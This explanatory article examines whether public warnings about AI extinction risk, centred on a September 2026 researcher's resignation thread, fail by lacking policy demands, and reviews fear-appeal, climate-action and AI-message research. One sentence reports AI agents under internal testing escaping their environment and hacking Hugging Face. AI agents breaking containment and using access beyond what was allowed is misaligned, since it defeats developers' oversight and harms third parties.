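# Policy demands and calls to action in public warnings about AI risk

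## The September 2026 resignation post and the complaint that it gave the public nothing to do

Since 2023 a growing number of AI researchers and executives have warned the public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some also propose a response, such as a pause in development, a treaty or a new law. Many do not, which leaves their listeners to work out what, if anything, to do. Whether that omission matters depends partly on how people respond to frightening messages and partly on how concern turns into legislation. A resignation in September 2026 brought the question to a far larger audience than earlier resignations of this kind had reached.

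### What Coxon wrote, and who agreed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons in a long thread on the social network X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks and can make itself more capable. In the line that news reports repeated most, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". He said they believed this could happen before the end of the decade.

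Coxon explained the race differently for each company. CTech's *“Gambling with our lives”: Anthropic researcher quits over race to superintelligence* reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He believed people at Anthropic had absorbed it but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to reach superintelligence responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on its own authority.

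Coxon thought that "warning shots" had made pacing agreements, in which American laboratories slow down together, more viable. In July, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. But he did not think the world was on track to prevent a global race, and he wrote that preventing one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." He ended by asking researchers still at the laboratories whether they wanted to start a "superintelligent RL run" (reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it) without a rigorous understanding of the system's mind, and whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions."

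The post had drawn more than 70 million views by the following evening, when PBS News Hour broadcast *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) puts the total at over 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, and roughly 1 million in 48 hours for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's and attributes the difference in views largely to timing. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov poll had both found at least 71% of respondents opposed to a data centre in their area, so the industry was already unpopular when Coxon wrote. Lichtenberg also cites Timur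 Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. Because this can happen with true or false claims, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

Current colleagues backed Coxon in public, which probably did more for his credibility than the view count. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees are, the more concerned they are. A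 third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes a post by Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board that week. Christiano expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment.

### The complaint in Fortune

Emily Forlini, a senior AI reporter at Fortune, published her commentary two days after the post. A friend who covers the arts for a local newsroom had asked her in a group chat what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini thought everyone should be asking the same question, but she found no answer in Coxon's thread to pass on.

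According to Forlini, Coxon identified no project in the pipeline that someone could shut down, shared no emails or screenshots, and gave no example of executives ignoring a sign that they were losing control of the technology. She added that he suggested no legislation, named no leader who should step down, and neither described in detail how Anthropic researches new models nor proposed an alternative to its approach. He addressed his main call to action to fellow AI researchers, although Forlini thought his media tour suggested that he wanted a general audience. Other people on social media told the public to call their legislators. Forlini judged that the warning, as it stood, was "more likely to create anxiety than change".

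Forlini cited two other journalists in support. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without proof of specific negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. The three agree less than the column implies. Forlini expected a vague warning to produce too little change, while Lorenz expected it to frighten people into enacting "terrible policy".

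Forlini was also less critical of Coxon than her column's headline suggests. She called the issue incredibly serious, rejected the view that he had done more harm than good, and credited him with giving up his Anthropic shares. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Forlini also allowed that his lack of detail might set an easier precedent for other insiders, who could then voice discomfort without carrying a burden of proof. If so, the thread's vagueness made it useful to someone like Benton, even though Forlini's friend found it useless for the same reason.

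TIME also noticed the gap that Forlini described. In *The AI Tipping Point*, it introduced its account of the episode, Perrigo (2026), as a story about alarm inside the industry and "the struggle to turn warnings into action". Other critics rejected the warning, or the people who endorsed it, and so did not object to the missing instructions. The newsletter Interconnects called estimates of annihilation useless and the whole discussion of existential risk poorly founded. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, criticized the Anthropic staff who had agreed with Coxon and still worked there. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on AI, has long held that such claims serve to hype the companies' models and capture their regulators. A well-drafted bill at the end of the thread would not have satisfied any of these critics, and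 it might have confirmed Sacks's suspicion.

### Missing evidence and missing instructions

Forlini's list mixes two complaints that call for different replies. One is that the post lacks evidence of wrongdoing, such as emails, screenshots or ignored warning signs. The other is that it doesn't tell readers what to do, such as which bill to support or which project to oppose. In the remarks Forlini quotes, Lorenz and Krietzberg complain only about the lack of evidence.

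On evidence, the critics describe the thread accurately but judge it by a standard that suits a different kind of claim. Several headlines called Coxon a whistleblower, and a whistleblower needs documents. Yet Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what comes later, since a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly notes that he called the laboratories' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake. Leaked documents could not settle such a forecast, but they could have supported his narrower claim that executives express more fear in private than in the press. Hubinger's and Marks's replies partly support that claim, at least for Anthropic, since both publicly stated beliefs that most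 companies would rather keep quiet.

Even if Coxon had published a full archive of internal messages, the complaint about the lack of instructions would still apply. Forlini's friend would have known more about Anthropic but still not known whom to call. A campaigner can hand out a bill number and a telephone script without any leaked documents. Not every listener starts by asking what to do, however. In a radio segment carried by KDNK (2026), a community station, the host found it hard to know how seriously to take Coxon's claim and asked how such a scenario could come about at all. A listener at that stage probably needs an explanation before an instruction.

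### Warning, demand, target and call to action

A *warning* is a public statement that a danger exists, whether or not it includes a remedy. A *policy demand*, or ask, is a statement of what should change, addressed to a *target* with the power to change it, such as a legislature, a ministry or a company's chief executive. A *call to action* is what the speaker asks the audience to do, such as write, call, march, vote, sign, donate or quit. The demand and the call usually go to different people. A campaigner might demand a moratorium from Congress and ask readers to telephone their representatives about it.

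Coxon's thread is plainly a warning. It also has a call to action, but only for people who work at AI laboratories. He urged them to call for "different conditions," which he left them to define, and he made no demand himself.

Forlini's account needs a qualification. Coxon suggested no legislation, but his thread did mention two possible remedies, pacing agreements and a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Neither was a full policy demand, though the ban came closest. He said it might eventually prove necessary, but he did not specify who should impose it, how long it should last, or what would count as an improvement. He could have drawn on an existing proposal. *'A gamble with our lives': Ex-Anthropic researcher warns of AI 'catastrophe'* (Hajdari, 2026) notes that five days before the thread, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to outlaw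 superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. Coxon did not mention the bill, but his interview with Megyn Kelly still covered allegations of a political motive and questions about a connection to it, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), a summary on Kelly's website.

Interviews over the following days began to show who Coxon wanted to act. Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, who had interviewed him on the day he resigned, told PBS News Hour that Coxon and others were putting the onus on government, and that they wanted the United States, China and other leading economies to coordinate a slowdown if AI became too powerful. Ramkumar was paraphrasing, and Coxon's own words were less specific. In a broadcast clip archived as Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he said AI developers were "begging to be regulated" and would love "some sort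 of international body" to let them proceed at a reasonable pace. On 13 September he welcomed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down, and described it as a substantial step towards what he had been talking about. By then he had indicated a general direction and roughly who should act, but he still had no text for legislators to vote on, and the public statements reported here gave ordinary listeners nothing to do.

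Coxon may not have been trying to give the public anything to do. "I wasn't actually hoping for any big response, really," he said in the same interview, reported in ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). If he wrote the thread for colleagues, it is fairer to judge it by what laboratory staff did, and at least three of them spoke up within days. But someone who gives a national newspaper an exclusive interview on the day he resigns presumably wants readers outside the office. A better defence is that a pretraining researcher can report at first hand what people inside the laboratories believe, but has no special competence in drafting statutes. On this view, Coxon did the part he was qualified to do and left the policy demand to others.

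Earlier public statements on AI risk had differed in what they asked for. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It made no policy demand. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until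 there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. Coxon's thread most resembles the May 2023 statement, but adds an appeal to colleagues.

Whether the missing demand weakened Coxon's appeal may depend on the reader, who could be a laboratory researcher deciding whether to speak up, a member of the public deciding whether to telephone a representative, or a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill. It also depends on what the thread is compared with. The thread clearly did more than silence would have, since politicians in Washington and London responded within about 48 hours. Forlini compared it with a more specific appeal. Had Coxon made one, she wrote, "we might have already seen some" actionable change. Nobody can check that against a single post, and view counts do not help, because Leike's and Coxon's nearly identical messages drew audiences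 that differed by a factor of about 25. A proper test would give all readers the same warning, add a demand for only some of them, and record what each group did.

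## Why fear without a course of action often fails to move people

Psychologists have run experiments close to this design since the 1950s, mostly on health. They study *fear appeals*, which are warnings that describe a danger to get people to adopt a recommended response, such as a vaccination. Their results support part of Forlini's complaint, because frightened people act more often when they have something to do and believe it will work. The same research gives little support to the stronger view that a warning without such advice does harm. It also deals mostly with dangers that, unlike superintelligence, one person can escape alone.

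### Acting on the danger or managing the fear

According to Worthington's textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*, the theory researchers use most often is the extended parallel process model. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed it in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why some frightening messages fail.

*Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) explains the process for people who write public warnings. Listeners first judge how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to reach them. Someone who finds the threat trivial or unlikely gives the warning no further thought. Witte's example is radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, partly because they assumed their own homes had less radon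 than average.

A listener who feels threatened then judges the remedy. *Response efficacy* is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger, and *self-efficacy* is the belief that one is able to carry it out. When both are high, people try to reduce the danger. For example, someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen uses it. When people think that nothing they can do would help, they try to reduce their fear instead. They avoid the subject, deny or minimize the threat, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. In Witte's summary, threat determines how intensely people respond, and efficacy determines what kind of response they make. *Appeal to fear in health care*, a review, lists defences that Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953, long before the model, including inattention and aggression towards the communicator.

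Listeners weigh the threat against their confidence in the remedy, and Witte calls the moment when the threat starts to outweigh that confidence the *critical point*. People with moderate confidence in a remedy become more willing to act as the threat grows, but only until it looks insurmountable. Then they stop trying to control the danger and try to control their fear instead. If this is right, a speaker who makes a warning more frightening without adding to the remedy can discourage such people from acting. Warnings of human extinction within a decade may run this risk, since they describe about as large a threat as anyone can.

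When a message leaves out the remedy, people rely on past experience and existing beliefs to judge whether one exists, according to Witte. A reader of Coxon's thread who had once helped pass a local law might call a representative unprompted, while one who had never contacted a politician might conclude that nothing could be done. The omission therefore probably weakened the thread most for readers with little political experience.

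Witte's examples of high threat and low efficacy are fairly similar to AI. They include reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology, which laypeople dread and feel they know little about. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. But in a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what measures would protect the public if one happened. Forlini's friend similarly asked what to do about the apocalypse.

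In a controversy, it is easy to misuse the model to dismiss skeptics as frightened. Witte counts denial and suspicion of the speaker as ways of coping with fear, but people also doubt warnings because they find the evidence poor. David Sacks, for example, calls talk of extinction hype. He may be wrong, but there is no evidence that he says so out of fear.

### A plan for getting a tetanus shot

An early experiment showed that a message can frighten people without getting them to act. Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, varied how much fear a message about tetanus aroused and whether it gave a general recommendation to get vaccinated or a specific plan for doing so. In the usual account, university students received leaflets, and the plan included a campus map with the health centre marked, the times when shots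 were available, and a request to work out when in the week to go.

Fear improved people's attitudes to the vaccine and strengthened their stated intention to get it, but the level of fear made no difference to whether they went. The plan did make a difference. Later accounts usually put the vaccination rate at about 28% with it and 3% without it. Students presumably knew where their health centre was, so the plan may have worked more by turning a vague intention into an appointment than by informing them.

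Leventhal and colleagues also found that people acted on the plan only if the message had frightened them at least a little. This supports the defence of Coxon's thread, because it implies that a warning is necessary even when it is not enough to make people act. On the same evidence, a more alarming thread would not have produced more phone calls, but a phone number and a script might have.

*Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a fear appeal, and vaccine uptake was the same in both groups. In the other articles, which did not measure behaviour, fear appeals generally improved attitudes, intentions and willingness to pass the message on.

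### Whether a frightening message backfires

Practitioners sometimes learn a strong version of Witte's conclusion. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary for health communicators, states that fear appeals can backfire if they do not explain how to reduce the risk. A weaker version is only that such appeals are less effective than those that do.

The meta-analysis *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that saw a frightening message with a group that saw a less frightening one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations between the group averages. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person in the group that saw the more frightening message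 would rank above about 61% of the comparison group.

Tannenbaum and colleagues then compared messages with and without an *efficacy statement*, an assurance that the listener could carry out the recommendation or that it would work. The average effect was 0.43 with such a statement (92 samples) and 0.21 without one (154 samples). Because the second figure is still clearly above zero, the results support the weaker claim that fear appeals work better with an efficacy statement, but not the stronger claim that they work only with one. They found no condition in which fear appeals reliably did harm.

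They also tested whether very frightening messages do damage, as the critical point implies. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, high fear did about as well as moderate fear (*d* = −0.05), but the margin of error, from −0.34 to 0.24, is wide enough to hide a real loss or gain. Another result is more encouraging for campaigners who ask people to do something once, such as telephone a legislator. Appeals for a single action had about twice the effect of appeals for a repeated one (0.43 against 0.21).

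Some researchers still dispute that fear appeals generally work. Peters, Ruiter and Kok reported negative effects in a smaller meta-analysis in 2013, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a continuing argument in which Kok and colleagues maintain that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. The comparison of efficacy statements is also limited because it is made across different studies, and those with efficacy statements may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the topic or the audience.

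For Coxon's thread, the definition of a fear appeal matters more than either objection. Tannenbaum and colleagues define it as a message about the harm that will befall people who do not adopt its recommendations. Even the messages in the weaker group therefore recommended some action, and lacked only the assurance that the action was feasible or effective. Coxon recommended nothing to the general public, so the 0.21 figure probably overstates the effect of a warning like this, and the finding that fear does not backfire applies to it only by extrapolation.

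### A vaccine and a letter

About four-fifths of the samples in the meta-analysis concerned health, and only 13 concerned the environment or society. This matters because a tetanus shot protects the person who gets it whatever anyone else does, but a letter to a legislator protects nobody unless many other people write too, and even then the legislator may ignore them.

Most adults can write a letter, so self-efficacy, in Witte's terms, is rarely the obstacle. Response efficacy is harder to establish because a letter, unlike a vaccine, works only through other people's actions. The writer has to believe that enough others will write, that legislators will then pass the measure, and that the measure will reduce the danger. Someone who gives each step an even chance, assuming the previous one succeeds, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. That estimate doesn't include how much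 difference one more letter makes. AI adds a further step, because a law in one country may achieve little if development moves to another.

*Collective efficacy* is the belief that a group can bring about a result by acting together. *Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change*, by Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, describes how scholars have added it to the model. A person will almost never believe that one letter will stop superintelligence, but might accept that a hundred thousand letters could get a bill through a committee.

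Collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together, does not remove the temptation to leave the work to others and could even increase it. If a hundred thousand people are going to write anyway, a reader who cares only about the result has little reason to join them. Experiments can test whether people reason this way, and the largest have been about climate change.

### What the climate trials found

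*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino et al., 2026) tested 17 short messages and exercises on 31,324 American adults. A control group watched a video about tying knots. Everyone then had the same opportunities to act, such as signing a petition, committing to attend a march, giving money to an environmental organization or writing a letter that the researchers delivered to a representative.

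The most consistently effective intervention combined collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together, with the emotional rewards of taking part. It presented successful campaigns, including the Sunrise Movement's part in the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 US climate law, along with the message that acting with others would make people happier. On a scale from 0 to 100, it raised public advocacy (marches, conversations, newsletters) by 10 points (0.30 standard deviations) and political advocacy (petitions, letters, support for candidates) by 6 points (0.16 standard deviations). Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports the same results as gains of 30% and nearly 14% over the control group, which sound larger.

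Follow-up experiments suggested that neither half of the message worked as well alone as the two did together. Friendship and enjoyment may partly counter the temptation to stay at home, because only people who turn up get them. Madalina Vlasceanu, the study's senior author, told Stanford that people choose personal climate actions mainly because they are easy, but that with collective action "you definitely want to do the thing that will work."

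One intervention followed warnings of rising seas, droughts and heat waves with an appeal to fairness and possible solutions, roughly as Witte would recommend, but it did less well than the hopeful message. The best intervention for getting people to write to their representatives, the outcome closest to what AI campaigners ask for, presented protecting the environment as patriotic. Neither fear nor collective efficacy was its main theme. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the share of people who wrote from 41% to about 47%.

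The 41% comes from people who had just watched someone tie knots, which suggests that an easy and immediate opportunity accounts for a good deal of action even without a persuasive message. They were paid participants with a letter form in front of them, so the general public is unlikely to act at such a rate. None of the effects showed up two weeks later, but only a quarter of the participants returned for the second survey, too few to settle whether anything lasted.

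*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) challenges the view that people fail to act mainly because they doubt that action would help. The study assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 interventions or a control group, then asked how much they intended to do about climate change and how much good each action would do if many people took it. Telling people how much various actions cut emissions convinced them that the actions mattered, but did not make them more inclined to act. Asking people to imagine living through a bad future that action could have prevented raised intentions the most. It also increased fear, anger and perceived risk, but did not change beliefs about the impact of action. Sinclair and colleagues concluded that changing such beliefs may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating people.

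The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The emissions figures showed how much a given action would save, while Goldwert and colleagues described campaigns that had already changed the law, which may be more persuasive about political action. Making a detailed plan also raised intentions in the 2025 study, for both collective and individual actions, consistent with the tetanus experiment. And the bad future in the imagination exercise was preventable by design, so it implied that something could be done. But the effects were small to medium, all the participants already believed in human-caused climate change, and the study measured intentions, which predicted clinic visits poorly in the tetanus experiment.

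Describing the future vividly does not always move people to act. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the year 2050, in some cases written as if by their own child. The letters increased parents' concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations. They also made the good future seem less likely. The results may differ from Sinclair's because these parents read about the future, while Sinclair's participants had to imagine and write about their own.

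The climate research includes one clear case of backfire. Sinclair and colleagues describe an earlier study in 63 countries, in which a message that aroused negative emotions made people 12% more willing to share climate information but reduced the effort they put into a task that funded tree planting. Forlini feared a similar effect from Coxon's thread, which reached an enormous audience that had little to do except share it.

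The best evidence here on behaviour outside surveys comes from a trial with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes how researchers showed advertisements for a local talk to more than 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford, inviting them to register interest. Some advertisements urged people not to stand by idly, and others made a polite request. The pictures showed floods, protests or a diverse group of people. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) reports that the urgent wording worked better than the polite request, and worked best with a picture of a flood, although people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred politeness.

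Witte's model would favour the combination of a threat and a direct instruction. But Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”*, reports that the best version drew clicks from only about 2% of people in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two. The researchers could not tell how many of those who clicked went to a talk.

Every advertisement in that trial invited people to do something, and every participant in Goldwert's study had access to a petition and a letter form. So neither study shows what a warning achieves when it offers no action. Experiments that use warnings about AI are a more direct test.

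The lack of a past success makes the climate findings even harder to apply to AI. Goldwert and colleagues could tell people about a campaign that had helped to pass a major law. When Coxon wrote, campaigners for a ban on superintelligence had no such victory to cite, only a five-day-old bill, so an honest appeal to collective efficacy would have had to use examples from other movements.

Health warnings and AI warnings also differ in what counts as success. Witte classed angry protests by people living near a nuclear reactor as a way of managing fear, alongside denial and avoidance. This makes sense for a health educator, since shouting at a power company does not protect anyone from radiation. For someone who wants a legislature to restrict AI companies, angry protests may be exactly the response the warning was meant to produce.

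## What experiments on AI-risk messages have found

Two recent studies ranked warnings about AI by how willing they made people to act, and warnings about extinction came last in both. Those warnings often ask the public for nothing, but the studies don't show whether that explains the ranking, because they compared different harms and neither tested the same warning with and without a demand. They are therefore better evidence about which danger campaigners should talk about than about whether Coxon should have named a bill.

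### The Social Change Lab trial

Social Change Lab, a British organization that studies protest movements, wanted to know why so few people join campaigns about AI when polls show that majorities are worried about it. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors back research projects, it described an experiment in which people would read about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The researchers would then measure how willing people were to act and whether they took a step such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

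In the resulting trial, in March 2026, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms. It preregistered the trial, recording its plans before collecting the data. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a technology founder, gives the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

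The 14 is an index score, not the percentage of people who were willing to act. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab rescaled its results so that the most effective harm set the maximum. If so, a large gap on the index could reflect a small difference in behaviour. For example, if the index measures each message's gain over a control group and the environmental message raised willingness to act by ten percentage points, the extinction message raised it by 1.4. If the environmental message raised it by only two points, the best and worst messages were less than two points apart. The post doesn't give the raw percentages needed to settle this.

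More than one in four participants then signed a real petition calling for AI regulation. The post presents this as proof that the results were not hypothetical, but the figure covers all participants, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than others. Even the full data might not show this clearly. If the lab kept the eight conditions in its proposal, each group had about 430 people, and the difference between any two groups' signing rates would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

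The petition also makes a missing demand a less likely explanation for extinction's low score. The lab's proposal varied only the harm, and everyone apparently had the same petition to sign, so people who read about extinction had something to do. They may still have doubted that signing would help, because a petition for AI regulation seems a much weaker response to human extinction than to a data centre's water use.

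According to the post, people were more likely to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected others they felt responsible for. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the lab did not assign people to be angry, and those already inclined to act may anger more easily. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that petitions expressing outrage spread further but did not attract more signatures. Leach, one of the researchers, suggested that condemning an injustice might satisfy people enough that they feel less need to do anything else. Coxon's thread could have had the same effect on people who shared it.

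The ranking may also depend on the news. The lab noticed that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the height of a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot on X, to make fake intimate images of others. Messages about extinction might have scored better in a trial run during the week of Coxon's resignation.

### An American ranking of eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference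 scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly. A message scores zero if people picked it as most likely and as least likely equally often.

Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last overall. The abstract's description of existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics" is slightly overstated, because it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

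Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All have a professional interest in mobilizing the public, but they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to do badly. They take the risk seriously and say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But Seismic's polling in June 2025 had already pointed to jobs and relationships, so the test partly checked a strategy that its authors favoured.

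A forced choice can show only which message people prefer. The study had no control group, so the lowest-ranked message might still move people more than no message would. People are also unreliable judges of what will move them, as LSE reported of the focus groups in the Extinction Rebellion trial.

Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. This message scored so low that excluding it raises the theme's average to zero. Differently written messages about extinction might have changed that theme's score as much.

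The two studies agree about extinction but not about jobs, which led the American ranking but scored only 58 in Britain. One reason may be that Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm, which ranked highest in Britain. Their focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So even messages on the most popular theme may need to include a policy demand, since many workers do not see their own job loss as something a legislature could prevent.

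### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological barriers. The first is that people avoid thinking about their own death. They cite terror management theory, according to which reminders of death make people cling to their existing worldview and dismiss the message. The second is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, which makes forecasts that AI will rapidly improve itself seem unrealistic. The third is the lack of a personal reference point. People engage more with information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

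The 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war, is an apparent counterexample because it affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience, since viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

They acknowledge that they infer these barriers from research on other subjects and have no direct evidence of them for AI. Their own ranking fits the barriers only loosely. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they came third. Even people without children ranked the messages about children second. Concern for others, which Social Change Lab also found, explains that result better than a personal reference point does.

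A simpler explanation is that many people do not believe AI will cause extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic outcomes unlikely. Witte's model predicts that people who think a threat is remote will ignore it, whatever remedy is offered. A demand would not help much until they had a reason to believe the warning.

The paper's other evidence comes from Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025. They rose then after news of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. These data at least show what people did, although searching takes little effort and follows the news closely. Besides its different subject, the Raine story had a named victim and a lawsuit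 against a particular company, which the statement did not. The data end a year before Coxon's thread.

The LessWrong post repeats the three barriers but misstates the third as extinction leaving no hero or victim to root for, which may be true but is not in the paper. The post also says Seismic found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, whereas the paper, citing the same Seismic report, describes such concern as steady at around 60%. These discrepancies are a reason to treat the post's figures for the British trial as provisional.

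### Belief, willingness and action

People who hear a longer explanation often change their minds about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject beforehand shifted more. But attendees were probably already curious about the subject, and the survey had no comparison group.

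*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal rules. These figures are probably too high, because participants in such studies can easily guess which answers the researcher hopes for. Still, together with the Harvard survey, they suggest that warnings about extinction can persuade people who spend a few minutes reading them, even if they are less persuasive than other messages when each is a single sentence.

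The LessWrong post cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This finding goes against some critics' fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that are already happening.

These studies provide little evidence that the messages led people to act. The Harvard survey and the pilot measured beliefs and attitudes. Trippenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring action by asking which message people thought would make them act. The petition in the British trial was a real action, though an easy one. None of these studies counted letters to legislators or attendance at meetings. The gap between intending and acting can be large, as it was for the students in the tetanus experiment.

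### The reply from campaigners

Some campaigners have tried the advice to start with other harms and given it up. One campaigner at PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of more capable AI, first hoped that people who joined for any reason would come to care about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After weighing the question for about a year, this campaigner concluded the opposite. Campaigners who tried frames such as copyright report that these brought in no recruits.

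Unlike most of the message tests, this experience concerns real behaviour, but nobody ran a controlled comparison. It also measures something different, since a group that counts only new members would miss an artist who is angry about copyright and might write to a legislator about AI without ever joining PauseAI. Trippenbach and colleagues add that people already active in AI safety are unusual in being able to face messages about death. If they are right, extinction could be the best frame for recruiting a few committed activists but a poor one for collecting many signatures. Which of these a campaign needs depends partly on whether it should build a broad coalition, which is a separate dispute.

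### Messages that name a remedy

A British study comes closer to testing the demand. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey by the firm Diffusion of a nationally representative sample of British adults. Respondents heard five policy messages and moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each moment. The online edition, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, reports that the highest-scoring messages all named a specific actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. Messages with a hopeful vision but no named actor or concrete plan did well while people listened, but much worse once people had time to reflect. These messages also divided people by party.

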